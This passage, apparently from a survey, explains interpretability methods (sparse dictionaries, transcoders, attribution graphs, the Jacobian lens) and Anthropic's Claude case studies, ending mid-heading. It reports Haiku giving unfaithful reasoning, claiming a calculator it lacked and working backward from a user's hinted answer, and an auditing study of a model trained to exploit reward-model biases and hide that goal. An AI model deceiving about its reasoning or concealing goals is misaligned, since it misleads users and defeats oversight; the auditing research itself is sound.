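More features reduce the reconstruction error, but perhaps not to zero. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to their GPT-4 dictionaries, where n is the number of features, k is the number active at once, and the error is the share of variance left unexplained:

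error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The second term does not contain n, so a larger dictionary cannot reduce it. With 128 active features, the formula gives an error of about 23 percent for a dictionary of 16 million features and about 20 percent for a billion, and the error never falls below about 18 percent at any size. Allowing more active features lowers this floor only slowly. The formula is a curve fitted over a limited range, and a better training method might have a lower floor, but the fit was substantially worse without one.

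The researchers had not expected the error to have a floor. They suggested that activations may contain other kinds of structure besides sparse features, with pure noise as the extreme case. Noise might not matter much for an explanation, but other structure would require a different tool, because larger dictionaries would not capture it. GPT-4 performs worse when the dictionary's reconstructions are spliced in, so some of the error matters, but this does not show whether the important part is at the floor or in the error that more features would remove. Larger language models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, so a dictionary that is adequate for one generation of models may be too small for the next.

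One response is to focus more on the part of the error that affects the model's output than on the total error. McDougall and colleagues briefly fine-tuned some trained dictionaries with an extra loss term that measures how much the model's predictions change when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. This shifts the dictionaries' capacity toward whatever the model uses, but it does not reveal what the error contains.

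### Whether the features are natural units

A dictionary of features is less useful if its contents depend on the size researchers choose for it. Anthropic's smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two in its place, and the largest had eleven more specific ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. The new features had similar directions and related meanings to the old one, so splitting could be harmless if it only adds detail. Larger dictionaries also found features that the smallest had missed entirely, including a group for earthquakes. But the method doesn't determine the size at which splitting should stop.

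Absorption is a worse problem, because it makes a feature's label wrong. David Chanin and colleagues described it in *A is for Absorption* (2024), after looking for features that represent a word's first letter. A feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" was active on most such words but not on "short", which had its own feature. The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose "starts with S" and "the word short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, each present at strength 1. Using a separate feature for each incurs a penalty of 2λ, where λ is the penalty's weight. A single feature pointing along their sum reproduces the same vector at strength √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ. Since "short" always starts with S, merging them adds no error, and the general feature becomes inactive on that word. A detector that relied on such a feature would miss cases its label implies it covers,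 which is alarming if the label is "deception".

Dictionaries of the same size can also contain different features. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained several dictionaries of 131,000 features each on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Only about 30 percent of the features were shared across runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues trained one dictionary on the feature directions of another. It split a feature for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They concluded that researchers should choose a dictionary's size to suit the task rather than expect any one size to be correct.

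A defender can answer that if a model has hundreds of millions of features and a dictionary has room for 131,000, two runs may simply find different true ones. I find this only partly convincing as a general defense of the method

Anthropic's results link a dictionary's coverage of a concept to how often that concept appears, so two training runs should agree at least on the common concepts. This is easy to check with Gemma Scope 2, which includes some dictionaries that differ only in their random seed.

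The main technical remedy is the Matryoshka dictionary, which McDougall and colleagues used for Gemma Scope 2. Training requires the first features in the list to reconstruct the activations on their own, and requires the same of progressively longer portions of the list, up to the whole. The general features must therefore reconstruct the activations without the specific ones, so there is less benefit to a general feature staying inactive in a case that a specific feature covers. McDougall and colleagues still list whether this resolves splitting as an open question.

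### The random-network control

Researchers usually judge whether a feature is interpretable by having a language model write an explanation of it and then testing whether the explanation predicts where the feature is active. Thomas Heap and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), ran this test on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. Although these models had learned nothing, dictionaries trained on them scored about as well in many settings as those from the trained models.

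This is possible because text has structure of its own. A random network still gives different tokens different vectors, so a dictionary can recover features for particular words, which are very easy to explain. The average score is therefore not good evidence that a dictionary has found something the model learned. The result does not show that the dictionaries of trained models contain only such features, since a random network has no evident way to represent a coding error across three programming languages. Heap and colleagues recommended measuring how abstract features are, with random networks as a routine baseline. Published scores are hard to interpret without that baseline.

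In 2024 Gao and colleagues tried the more demanding test of simulating features from their explanations, which were short word patterns with wildcards. Using the simulated features, GPT-2 small predicted text better than an explanation based on pairs of adjacent words would allow, and larger, sparser dictionaries did better still. This baseline is weak, but the method improved with scale on this test, and wrong explanations lower the score.

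### Representations and computation

Sparse dictionaries work on large models, which was in doubt in 2023. They have also revealed concepts that nobody had thought to look for, which a probe for a concept chosen in advance cannot do. But a dictionary describes what is present at one point in a network, and a complete explanation must also cover how the network produced it and what the network does with it next.

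Anthropic's paper also tested how features affect the model's output. The team gave Claude 3 Sonnet the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and switched off each active feature in turn. The features for wanting to be alone and for sadness had the largest effect on whether the model answered "sad" or "happy". The experiment does not show how the earlier layers derived sadness from John's words, or how the later layers used either feature.

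OpenAI listed the same limitation. Gemma Scope 2 includes dictionaries that read and write at several layers, to recover features spread across them. It also includes transcoders, which approximate an MLP layer's computation so that researchers can trace one feature's effect on another.

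## How circuit tracing builds a graph of one computation

Circuit tracing links the features active at different points in a model, so researchers can follow a computation from the prompt to the output. Anthropic published its version in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model. The method produces an attribution graph, which shows how features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt.

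Lindsey and colleagues introduce circuit tracing with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". A person would probably take two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. A model might do the same, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences. The answer would be the same either way, so we can't tell from the output alone which happened.

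### From autoencoders to transcoders

Suppose sparse autoencoders have found a "Dallas" feature before an MLP layer and a "Texas" feature after it. Thousands of neurons lie between the two, and each responds nonlinearly to the sum of its inputs. The effect of "Dallas" on "Texas" therefore depends on what else is active, so no fixed number describes the connection.

A transcoder avoids this problem because its sparse features read the vector that enters an MLP layer and predict the vector that comes out. In 2024 Jacob Dunefsky and colleagues traced circuits using a separate transcoder for each layer. As in a sparse autoencoder, each feature reads through an encoder vector and writes through a decoder vector. The dot product of one feature's decoder vector with a later feature's encoder vector gives the strength of the direct connection between them. These connections are linear because the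 nonlinearity is inside the features.

Anthropic's variant is the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, with a different decoder vector for each. Write x_ℓ for the residual stream entering the MLP at layer ℓ, and y_ℓ for the MLP's output. The feature strengths a_ℓ and the transcoder's approximation ŷ_ℓ are:

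a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ · x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D(1→ℓ) · a_1 + D(2→ℓ) · a_2 + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) · a_ℓ

E_ℓ is the encoder matrix for layer ℓ, and D(k→ℓ) is the decoder matrix through which features in layer k write to layer ℓ. Training minimizes the squared error ‖y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ‖², summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty of λ · tanh(c · ‖d‖ · a) for each feature, where d is the feature's decoder vectors joined end to end, a is its activation, and λ and c are constants. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty hardly grows once a feature is strongly active.

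Cross-layer transcoders shorten the paths in the graph because each feature can write to many layers. In many models the residual stream grows as it passes through the layers, so later layers have to amplify old information to keep it from being drowned out. Per-layer transcoders represent each round of amplification with a new feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. For one analogy about capitals, the average path from prompt to output was 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder. Merging these steps also hides any interactions along the chain in the real model, which is one way a transcoder can misrepresent a circuit.

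The team trained transcoders of several sizes on Haiku and on a small 18-layer research model. These are the figures for the largest:

| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features, all layers together | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average features active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalized reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |

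Ameisen and colleagues estimated how long outside researchers would need to train transcoders for Google's open Gemma 2 models. A transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter model would take roughly 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, and one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,844 hours. The second transcoder would take about 18 times as long for a model 4.5 times as large, partly because the estimate also assumes more features and more training text.

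### Replacing the MLP layers

Researchers can use a trained transcoder to build a replacement model. They run the original model but replace the output of every MLP layer with the transcoder's approximation, leaving the attention layers unchanged. With the largest transcoder for the research model, the replacement model produced the same most likely next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by including only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. The mismatches occur partly because errors compound, since each layer's features receive a residual stream that earlier approximations have already distorted.

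A model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining it. For any prompt they want to study, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its internal values.
2. They substitute the transcoder for the MLP layers.
3. They freeze the attention patterns, which are the weights with which each position draws on earlier ones, at their recorded values. They do the same with the numbers by which the model divides the residual stream to normalize it.
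4. At every token and layer, they add an error term equal to the real MLP output minus the transcoder's approximation.

The local replacement model now gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. The outputs must match because the error terms add back whatever the transcoder missed, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it farther away.

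### Computing an edge

An attribution graph has four kinds of node:

- The tokens of the prompt.
- The features active at each token, with a separate node for each position.
- Error nodes, which carry the error terms. They feed into other nodes but have no inputs, so nobody can trace them back.
- The candidate next tokens, taken in order of probability until they cover 95 percent of it, up to a maximum of ten.

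The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is the source's strength multiplied by a weight that adds up every linear path between them:

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

w(s→t) = Σ d_s(ℓ)ᵀ · J(ℓ) · e_t

The sum runs from the source's layer to the layer before the target's. Here d_s(ℓ) is the source's decoder vector for layer ℓ and e_t is the target's encoder vector. The matrix J(ℓ) combines all the routes information can take from the source's output at layer ℓ to the target's input without passing through an MLP. The information can stay at the same position in the residual stream, or attention heads can carry it to a later position, scaled by their frozen attention weights.

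In an invented example with two-number vectors, a "Texas" feature in layer 2 has a strength of 3. For each unit of strength, it writes (0.6, 0.2) to layer 2 and (0.2, 0.4) to layer 3. A "say Austin" feature in layer 4, at the last token of the prompt, has the encoder vector (1, 2). The only route between the two features is an attention head in layer 4 that has a frozen attention weight of 0.5 and otherwise leaves vectors unchanged. The first write contributes 0.5 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 0.5, and the second contributes 0.5 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2) = 0.5. These add up to a weight of 1.0 between the features, so the edge is 3 × 1.0 = 3.

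The edges into a feature add up to its input before the activation threshold is applied. If "say Austin" also receives 2 from a "say a capital" feature, 0.5 from an error node and −1.5 from a feature for some other city, its total input is 4. Every feature's activity on the prompt can be broken down exactly in this way, though some of the contributions may come from error nodes.

### Scoring, pruning and grouping

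Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges. To find the ones that matter, Ameisen and colleagues take absolute values and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. In the invented case the absolute values total 7, so "Texas" supplies 3/7 of the input to "say Austin", or 43 percent, and the error node supplies 7 percent. If N is the matrix of these shares, the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length is:

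B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

The completeness score is the share of node inputs that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that researchers can trace all the way back to the prompt's tokens. If the path from prompt to output has three steps and 20 percent of the input at each step is error, completeness is 80 percent, but the replacement score is 0.8³, or about 51 percent.

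For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the research model completes with "telephone", the graph built with cross-layer transcoders had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With per-layer transcoders, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. Averaged over a larger set of prompts, switching to cross-layer transcoders brought the biggest improvement, and adding features brought large but diminishing returns.

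Pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98 percent of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. Pruned graphs often still have hundreds of nodes and can be hard to read. Harsher pruning makes the graph simpler but less complete. On one acronym prompt, completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 nodes and 0.58 with 27 nodes.

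Researchers then group related features by hand into what Anthropic calls supernodes. In a prompt about a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's initial D mattered for predicting the acronym, so the team treated the three features as one. The team tried clustering features automatically, but no method covered all the groupings it needed.

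The published diagrams show only a selection of these groups. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behavior these diagrams account for, because the diagrams omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features for "this is a math problem". The published scores therefore describe the larger graphs from which the diagrams are drawn. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) scores simplified graphs, which it builds by grouping features according to how they respond to test prompts. Over five prompts, including some about capitals, these graphs had a mean completeness of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.54.

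### From Dallas to Austin

In Haiku's graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes naming a capital. Both the Texas features and the "say a capital" group feed into "say Austin", which raises the probability of that token. A shortcut edge also runs from "Dallas" to "say Austin" without passing through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that two-step reasoning and the shortcut coexist.

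The graph describes the local replacement model, so the team tested it by intervening on Haiku. To inhibit a group of features, they set each one to a negative multiple of its original strength and calculated how that would change the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer. They then held those outputs at the changed values and let Haiku compute the later layers. Holding the outputs fixed avoids the double counting that would occur if they added the features' decoder vectors at every layer, since a change at layer 2 may already cause part of the change at layer 3.

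Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the Texas features and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left the Texas features mostly unchanged. When the researchers inhibited "say a capital", Haiku continued with words that are not capitals. They had labeled and grouped the features before running these tests, so they could not adjust the groups to suit the results.

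For the swap, they traced the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching graph, with California features in place of the Texas ones. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Swapping in places that are not US states sometimes worked too, but the researchers had to inject the features more strongly.

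The swap is the best evidence for the intermediate step. If Haiku had only memorized a link between Dallas and Austin, changing the state features should not have produced the capital of the other state. But the swap does not show how much of the ordinary answer comes from the two-step route rather than the shortcut, because the intervention was much stronger than anything in normal use. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the intervention strengths by trial and error, and that setting features to zero is often too weak to change the output. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism.

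### How well predictions match interventions

Some agreement between the graph and the interventions is nearly automatic. With attention frozen, one feature's direct effect on another is a fixed linear quantity, so inhibiting the first almost has to change the second as predicted. Ameisen and colleagues say the real test is indirect effects, where one feature acts on a second, which acts on a third. Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the model's final output.

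In a broader test, the team ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graphs predicted. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and is 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.72. So the graphs are a fairly good guide to which features most influence which others.

Predicting the exact effect of a change inside the model is harder. The researchers made the same change to the research model and to its local replacement and compared the downstream effects. One layer later, the two effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The normalized squared error was already about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers, especially in the size of the effects. The team suspects that this is partly due to freezing the normalization.

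Larger transcoders did no better on this test, and if anything did slightly worse. They reconstruct activations more accurately, and their features are easier to interpret, but those scores alone would overstate how much scale improves the explanations. The evidence that the explanations follow the model's own mechanism stayed about the same.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even these examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

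Circuit tracing can fail when too much of the graph consists of error nodes. The team gave Haiku a request for malware written with garbled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost every node on the garbled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal features came from. Transcoders have trouble with unusual prompts because they differ from the text the transcoders were trained on. This is a problem for safety researchers, who often want to explain how a model responds to such prompts.

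Suppression is also difficult to see because the graph shows only active features. Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar names inhibit them. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher has to know why the declining features were inactive. To get around this, the team compared a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looked for features active in one but not the other. This works when researchers already suspect what is missing. Otherwise they would have to search tens of millions of inactive features.

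Every graph also belongs to a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to go further by calculating weights between features that hold for any text. For a source s and a target t, this virtual weight V is the dot product of t's encoder vector with the sum of s's decoder vectors for the layers in between. Unfortunately, millions of features share the same residual stream, so many pairs have large weights although they are never active together. The team calls this interference and reduces it by rescaling:

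adjusted weight = V · E[a_s · a_t] / E[a_t]

E is the average over a large sample of text, so pairs of features that are never active together get a weight of zero. The remaining connections are easier to interpret, but inhibition is lost again, since a feature that reliably suppresses another is never active at the same time as it. The approach worked best on two-digit addition, where the researchers could run all 10,000 problems and considered only the features involved. Elsewhere they found the general weights hard to understand.

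The features may be too specific for a mechanism described on one prompt to apply to another. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Features also became less general as the transcoder grew.

### Explaining attention

A graph built with frozen attention does not show why a head attended where it did, which is sometimes the whole explanation. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but does not show why the model attended to that word, although researchers had explained this kind of copying in much smaller models years before.

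Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method four months later. A head scores each earlier position by comparing a query, computed from the current position, with a key, computed from the earlier one. Write x_q and x_k for the residual stream at the two positions. The score is then:

score = x_qᵀ · W_QK · x_k

W_QK is a fixed matrix for each head. A sparse autoencoder can rewrite each vector as a sum of features plus a bias and an error. Multiplying out the two sums splits the score into one term for each pair of features:

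contribution of features i and j = a_i · a_j · (d_iᵀ · W_QK · d_j)

The bias and error terms combine in the same way. With 100 features active at each position, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for each pair of positions, and the researchers list the largest.

Kamath and colleagues also needed to know which attention heads carried each edge in the graph. This is impractical with transcoders because information can pass through a different head at every layer. In a model with 10 heads per layer, two features six layers apart could be connected by 11⁶ (about 1.8 million) routes, counting the option of skipping attention at each layer. The team instead trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so each edge crosses only one layer and passes through at most one head. This meant giving up the linear treatment of MLP layers, which had been the reason for using transcoders.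 The team had tried to keep it by using dictionaries for the attention layers, but errors built up until error nodes dominated the graphs.

On the Aunt Sally prompt, the researchers found that one set of heads copies information from "Aunt" to the name that follows it, creating a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles specifically. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys, Haiku stopped copying "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. They had to intervene on 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads, apparently because other heads compensated. Freezing the remaining heads cut the number needed by more than half, so self-repair affects experiments on attention too.

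The researchers also used the extension to study how Haiku answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow. Some attention heads attended to "banana" when the color in the question was right and others when it was wrong. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries was enough to change the answer to no. The researchers had expected Haiku to work out the banana's color and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

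For a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the team could explain that Haiku used attention heads that attend to "correct answer" features to locate the right option, but not fully how it had identified that answer as correct, because error nodes hid part of the computation. The method is also limited because it explains a head's scores one position at a time, while the attention pattern depends on how the scores at different positions compare. Researchers still have to look by hand for whatever kept a head from attending elsewhere.

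*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) addresses the same problem within the attention head. It divides the head's query-key space into a few interpretable directions, instead of multiplying out every pair of features from a large dictionary. Because the attention score is linear in the query, it is the sum of the contributions from these directions and a remainder they don't explain. The paper tests this on heads that select items of a given category and on features that bind pieces of information together. Earlier work had shown that such mechanisms exist but had not located the directions that encode them.

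## What circuit tracing found in production Claude models

Anthropic first used attribution graphs extensively on Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024. Besides the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model writes rhymes, adds numbers, declines questions and explains its own arithmetic. They tested these graphs, like the Dallas one, by intervening on the model.

### Planning a rhyme

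The team gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed that features for the rhyming sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line break, before the second line had begun. The "rabbit" features promoted the final word and also fed into features for comparisons, which helped to produce the word "like" earlier in the line. The researchers had expected Haiku to write the line word by word and choose a rhyme only at the end.

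When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a different line ending in "habit". In a test with another planned word, "green", steering changed the ending only when the researchers applied it at the line break. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" features into a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time. In one poem, the injection changed the line "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

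The 70 percent figure measures how often planted features can control the ending, not how often Haiku plans on its own. The team found features for planned words in only about half the poems it examined. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the words Haiku planned.

### Adding two numbers

Given "calc: 36+59=", Haiku answers 95. The graph has two main paths. One estimates the sum by combining features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" into a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds the exact last digit by combining features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 into a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

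Inhibiting the features that combine 6 and 9 spread Haiku's answers over a range of about five numbers, as expected if only the approximate path still worked. Inhibiting the approximate features for the two inputs weakened the approximate path but did not affect the last-digit path.

The 6-and-9 feature was also active in text with no plus sign, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. There, Haiku has to predict the year of publication, which is 1995, or 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the label is right, because few people would have expected addition in a citation.

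When asked how it got 95, Haiku replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the graph for this longer prompt contained the same approximate and exact features. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

### Known and unknown names

The researchers asked Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays and asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented person. Haiku answered "Basketball" for Jordan and apologized that it could find no record of Batkin. According to the graphs, the features for declining to answer are active by default when the prompt is formatted as a conversation with an assistant, unless features for familiar names or known answers inhibit them.

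Activating the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt made Haiku name a sport, such as chess, apparently at random. Inhibiting them on the Jordan prompt sometimes made it give answers such as "Hypothetical". Unexpectedly, activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. The interventions that worked had to be very strong, as in the Dallas experiments.

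The partial account still helps explain a real error. When the team asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. The familiar-name features were weakly active, and strongly inhibiting them made Haiku decline to answer. The name's familiarity seems to have been enough to suppress the default refusal, even though Haiku lacked an answer. If so, such errors should be most common for people whose names are familiar to a model that has learned little else about them. Researchers could test this without looking inside the model.

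### Written reasoning that does not match the computation

Models often write out their reasoning before giving an answer, but the text may not describe how they reached it. The team compared three cases. In the first, Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it computing the square root of 64. In the other two, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot compute directly. Without a hint, Haiku claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none. The graph contained no sign of a calculation, but it was too incomplete to rule one out.

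In the last case, the user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and got 4, and the next step after finding the cosine was to multiply it by 5. The graph showed Haiku working backward from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 to give the cosine as 0.8. Inhibiting the features for "4", "5" and division by 5 moved Haiku's value for the cosine away from 0.8. When the researchers varied the user's answer, Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at the suggested number, but in the square-root problem it kept to the right answer.

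Varying the hint, which requires no access to the model's internals, would have been enough to show that Haiku's reasoning depended on the hint. The graph also shows the backward division, but not why Haiku attended to the hint, because the method freezes attention. The researchers chose these prompts knowing roughly what they would find, so the experiment doesn't show that graphs would expose false reasoning in an ordinary conversation.

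### What the selection of cases implies

These cases all come from the quarter or so of prompts on which the method worked well, and Lindsey and colleagues call them existence proofs and "undoubtedly a biased sample". The cases make it reasonable to conclude that Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme, but they do not show how often it plans, or that it generally reasons in steps a person can follow.

The selection probably makes the model look tidier than it is. A prompt is likely to give a readable graph if the transcoder has features for the important concepts and the main steps don't depend on attention. In one of the study's medical examples, a pregnant patient had high blood pressure. Her symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and those features promoted a question about her vision. Inhibiting the preeclampsia features changed the question to one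 about appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem that the model had also represented. In another example, a man had swollen ankles and shortness of breath. Haiku produced a question about chest pain, which is an excellent way to tell heart failure from a blocked coronary artery. But the graph was messier, and the researchers could not tell whether the model had compared the two diagnoses at all.

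The one-quarter figure is the team's rough estimate of how often it was satisfied on prompts it chose to try, not a share of Haiku's behavior. Most were short prompts where the interesting step came down to a single token. That rate could be much lower for long conversations or for an agent working through a codebase.

### Graphs as an auditing tool

Safety auditors want to know whether a model has hidden goals. Lindsey and colleagues tried their method on a model that Marks and colleagues had given such a goal for an auditing exercise. Its training text described supposed biases in reward models (the systems that score a model's answers during training), such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. The model learned to cater to these biases and not to disclose this.

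The team trained a transcoder with 10 million features on this model and found one that represented the biases. That feature was active on all 100 short prompts tested in conversation format, but on only 1 of them without the format. This suggests that training had tied the goal to the assistant character in general.

The graphs then showed how the goal affected particular answers. Asked for a one-line poem, the model often added an unrequested rhyme about the poem itself. The bias features combined with poetry features to activate features for adding something to a finished text. Inhibiting the bias features cut the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48 to 12 percent. After a list of law schools, the model advised the user to call 9-1-1 in 42 percent of samples and to vote in 56 percent. Inhibiting the features cut these rates to 6 and 0 percent. Asked for the best ingredient for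 a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", mostly because of features other than the bias features that are active in recipes generally, so training had apparently created a direct habit as well as the goal.

These effects are large, and distinguishing a goal from a habit would be valuable in a real audit, but the researchers knew the goal before they began. One reader of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the research, hoped to see circuit tracing tried on cases with more outside validation, such as hard auditing games. Lindsey and colleagues warned against exaggerating how ready the method was. They wrote that finding no problem in a model would be only very modest evidence of safety, because the method could easily have missed the computation that mattered.

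### The global workspace paper

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a large study of its newer models based on a different tool. The study starts from global workspace theory, a neuroscientific account of consciousness. According to the theory, most brain processes run separately and outside awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can read. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), contrasts the brain's control of posture and breathing with a deliberate plan, which a person can describe and reason about. The researchers asked whether language models contain a set of representations with a similar function to the workspace. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

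Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an internal vector tends to make the model produce. Write h_ℓ(t) for the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final(t′) for the last layer's vector at the same or a later position. The lens for a layer is one matrix:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

The derivative measures how a small change in the earlier vector changes the final one. The researchers average it over positions and over 1,000 prompts, so that it reflects the model's general tendencies and not one context. To read a particular vector, they apply the matrix and then the model's usual conversion into token probabilities:

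readout = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ))

W_U is the matrix that turns the final vector into a score for each token, and norm is the model's usual rescaling. The result is a ranked list of words that the model may say immediately or later, or may not say at all. The calculation also gives each token its own direction at each layer. The researchers define the J-space as the set of all vectors that can be made by combining a small number of these directions, usually 25 at most.

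On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with a hidden intermediate step, these swaps produced the expected new answer 54 percent of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

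In a second test, the researchers checked whether these directions matter more than the rest of the representation. They derived a vector for each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside typically contained only about 10 to 15 percent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61 percent of 90 prompts, compared with 28 percent for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder while holding the concept's J-space activity at its original value, the answer changed on only 6 percent. This is strong evidence that the part inside the J-space accounts for most of the concept's causal effect on the answer in tasks of this kind.

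Other tasks do not depend on it. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. Removing the ten strongest directions at each position over a wide band of layers reduced accuracy almost to zero on problems with a hidden step, but barely affected tasks such as judging sentiment or extracting an answer from a text.

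### A finding about representations

*J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, points out that the Haiku study had already traced hidden reasoning steps, rhyme planning and circuits shared between languages. The new paper repeated versions of the last two. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 planned to end the next line with "fight". Swapping the planned "fight" for "light" changed "coming fight" to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too. Asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model represented the English word "big" on the way to its answer. The lens doesn't use a transcoder, so these results make it less likely that the 2025 findings were artifacts of one.

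The main result is nevertheless about representations. The lens replaces all the later layers with one averaged matrix, which leaves out the individual steps that make up a circuit. For example, on (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers of Opus 4.5, and separate interventions confirmed the order. This does not explain how the model turned 4 and 17 into 21, whereas the graph for 36 + 59 in the older Haiku described how parts of the model produced the sum.

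The researchers identified the 1 percent of attention heads in the middle layers that were best at copying J-space content from one token to another. In one experiment, they planted a concept in the model's activations and asked the model what it detected. Switching off these heads cut the rate at which the model named the concept from 54 to 9 percent, while switching off random heads caused no similar drop. This identifies components that carry many concepts between tokens, but it does not trace the steps behind a particular answer.

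Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces responses from invited experts, including two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe the finding as a "reportable subframe" in a band of intermediate layers. A subframe here is a subset of the directions the model uses to represent things, so they too describe the finding in terms of representations.

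### Audits of newer models

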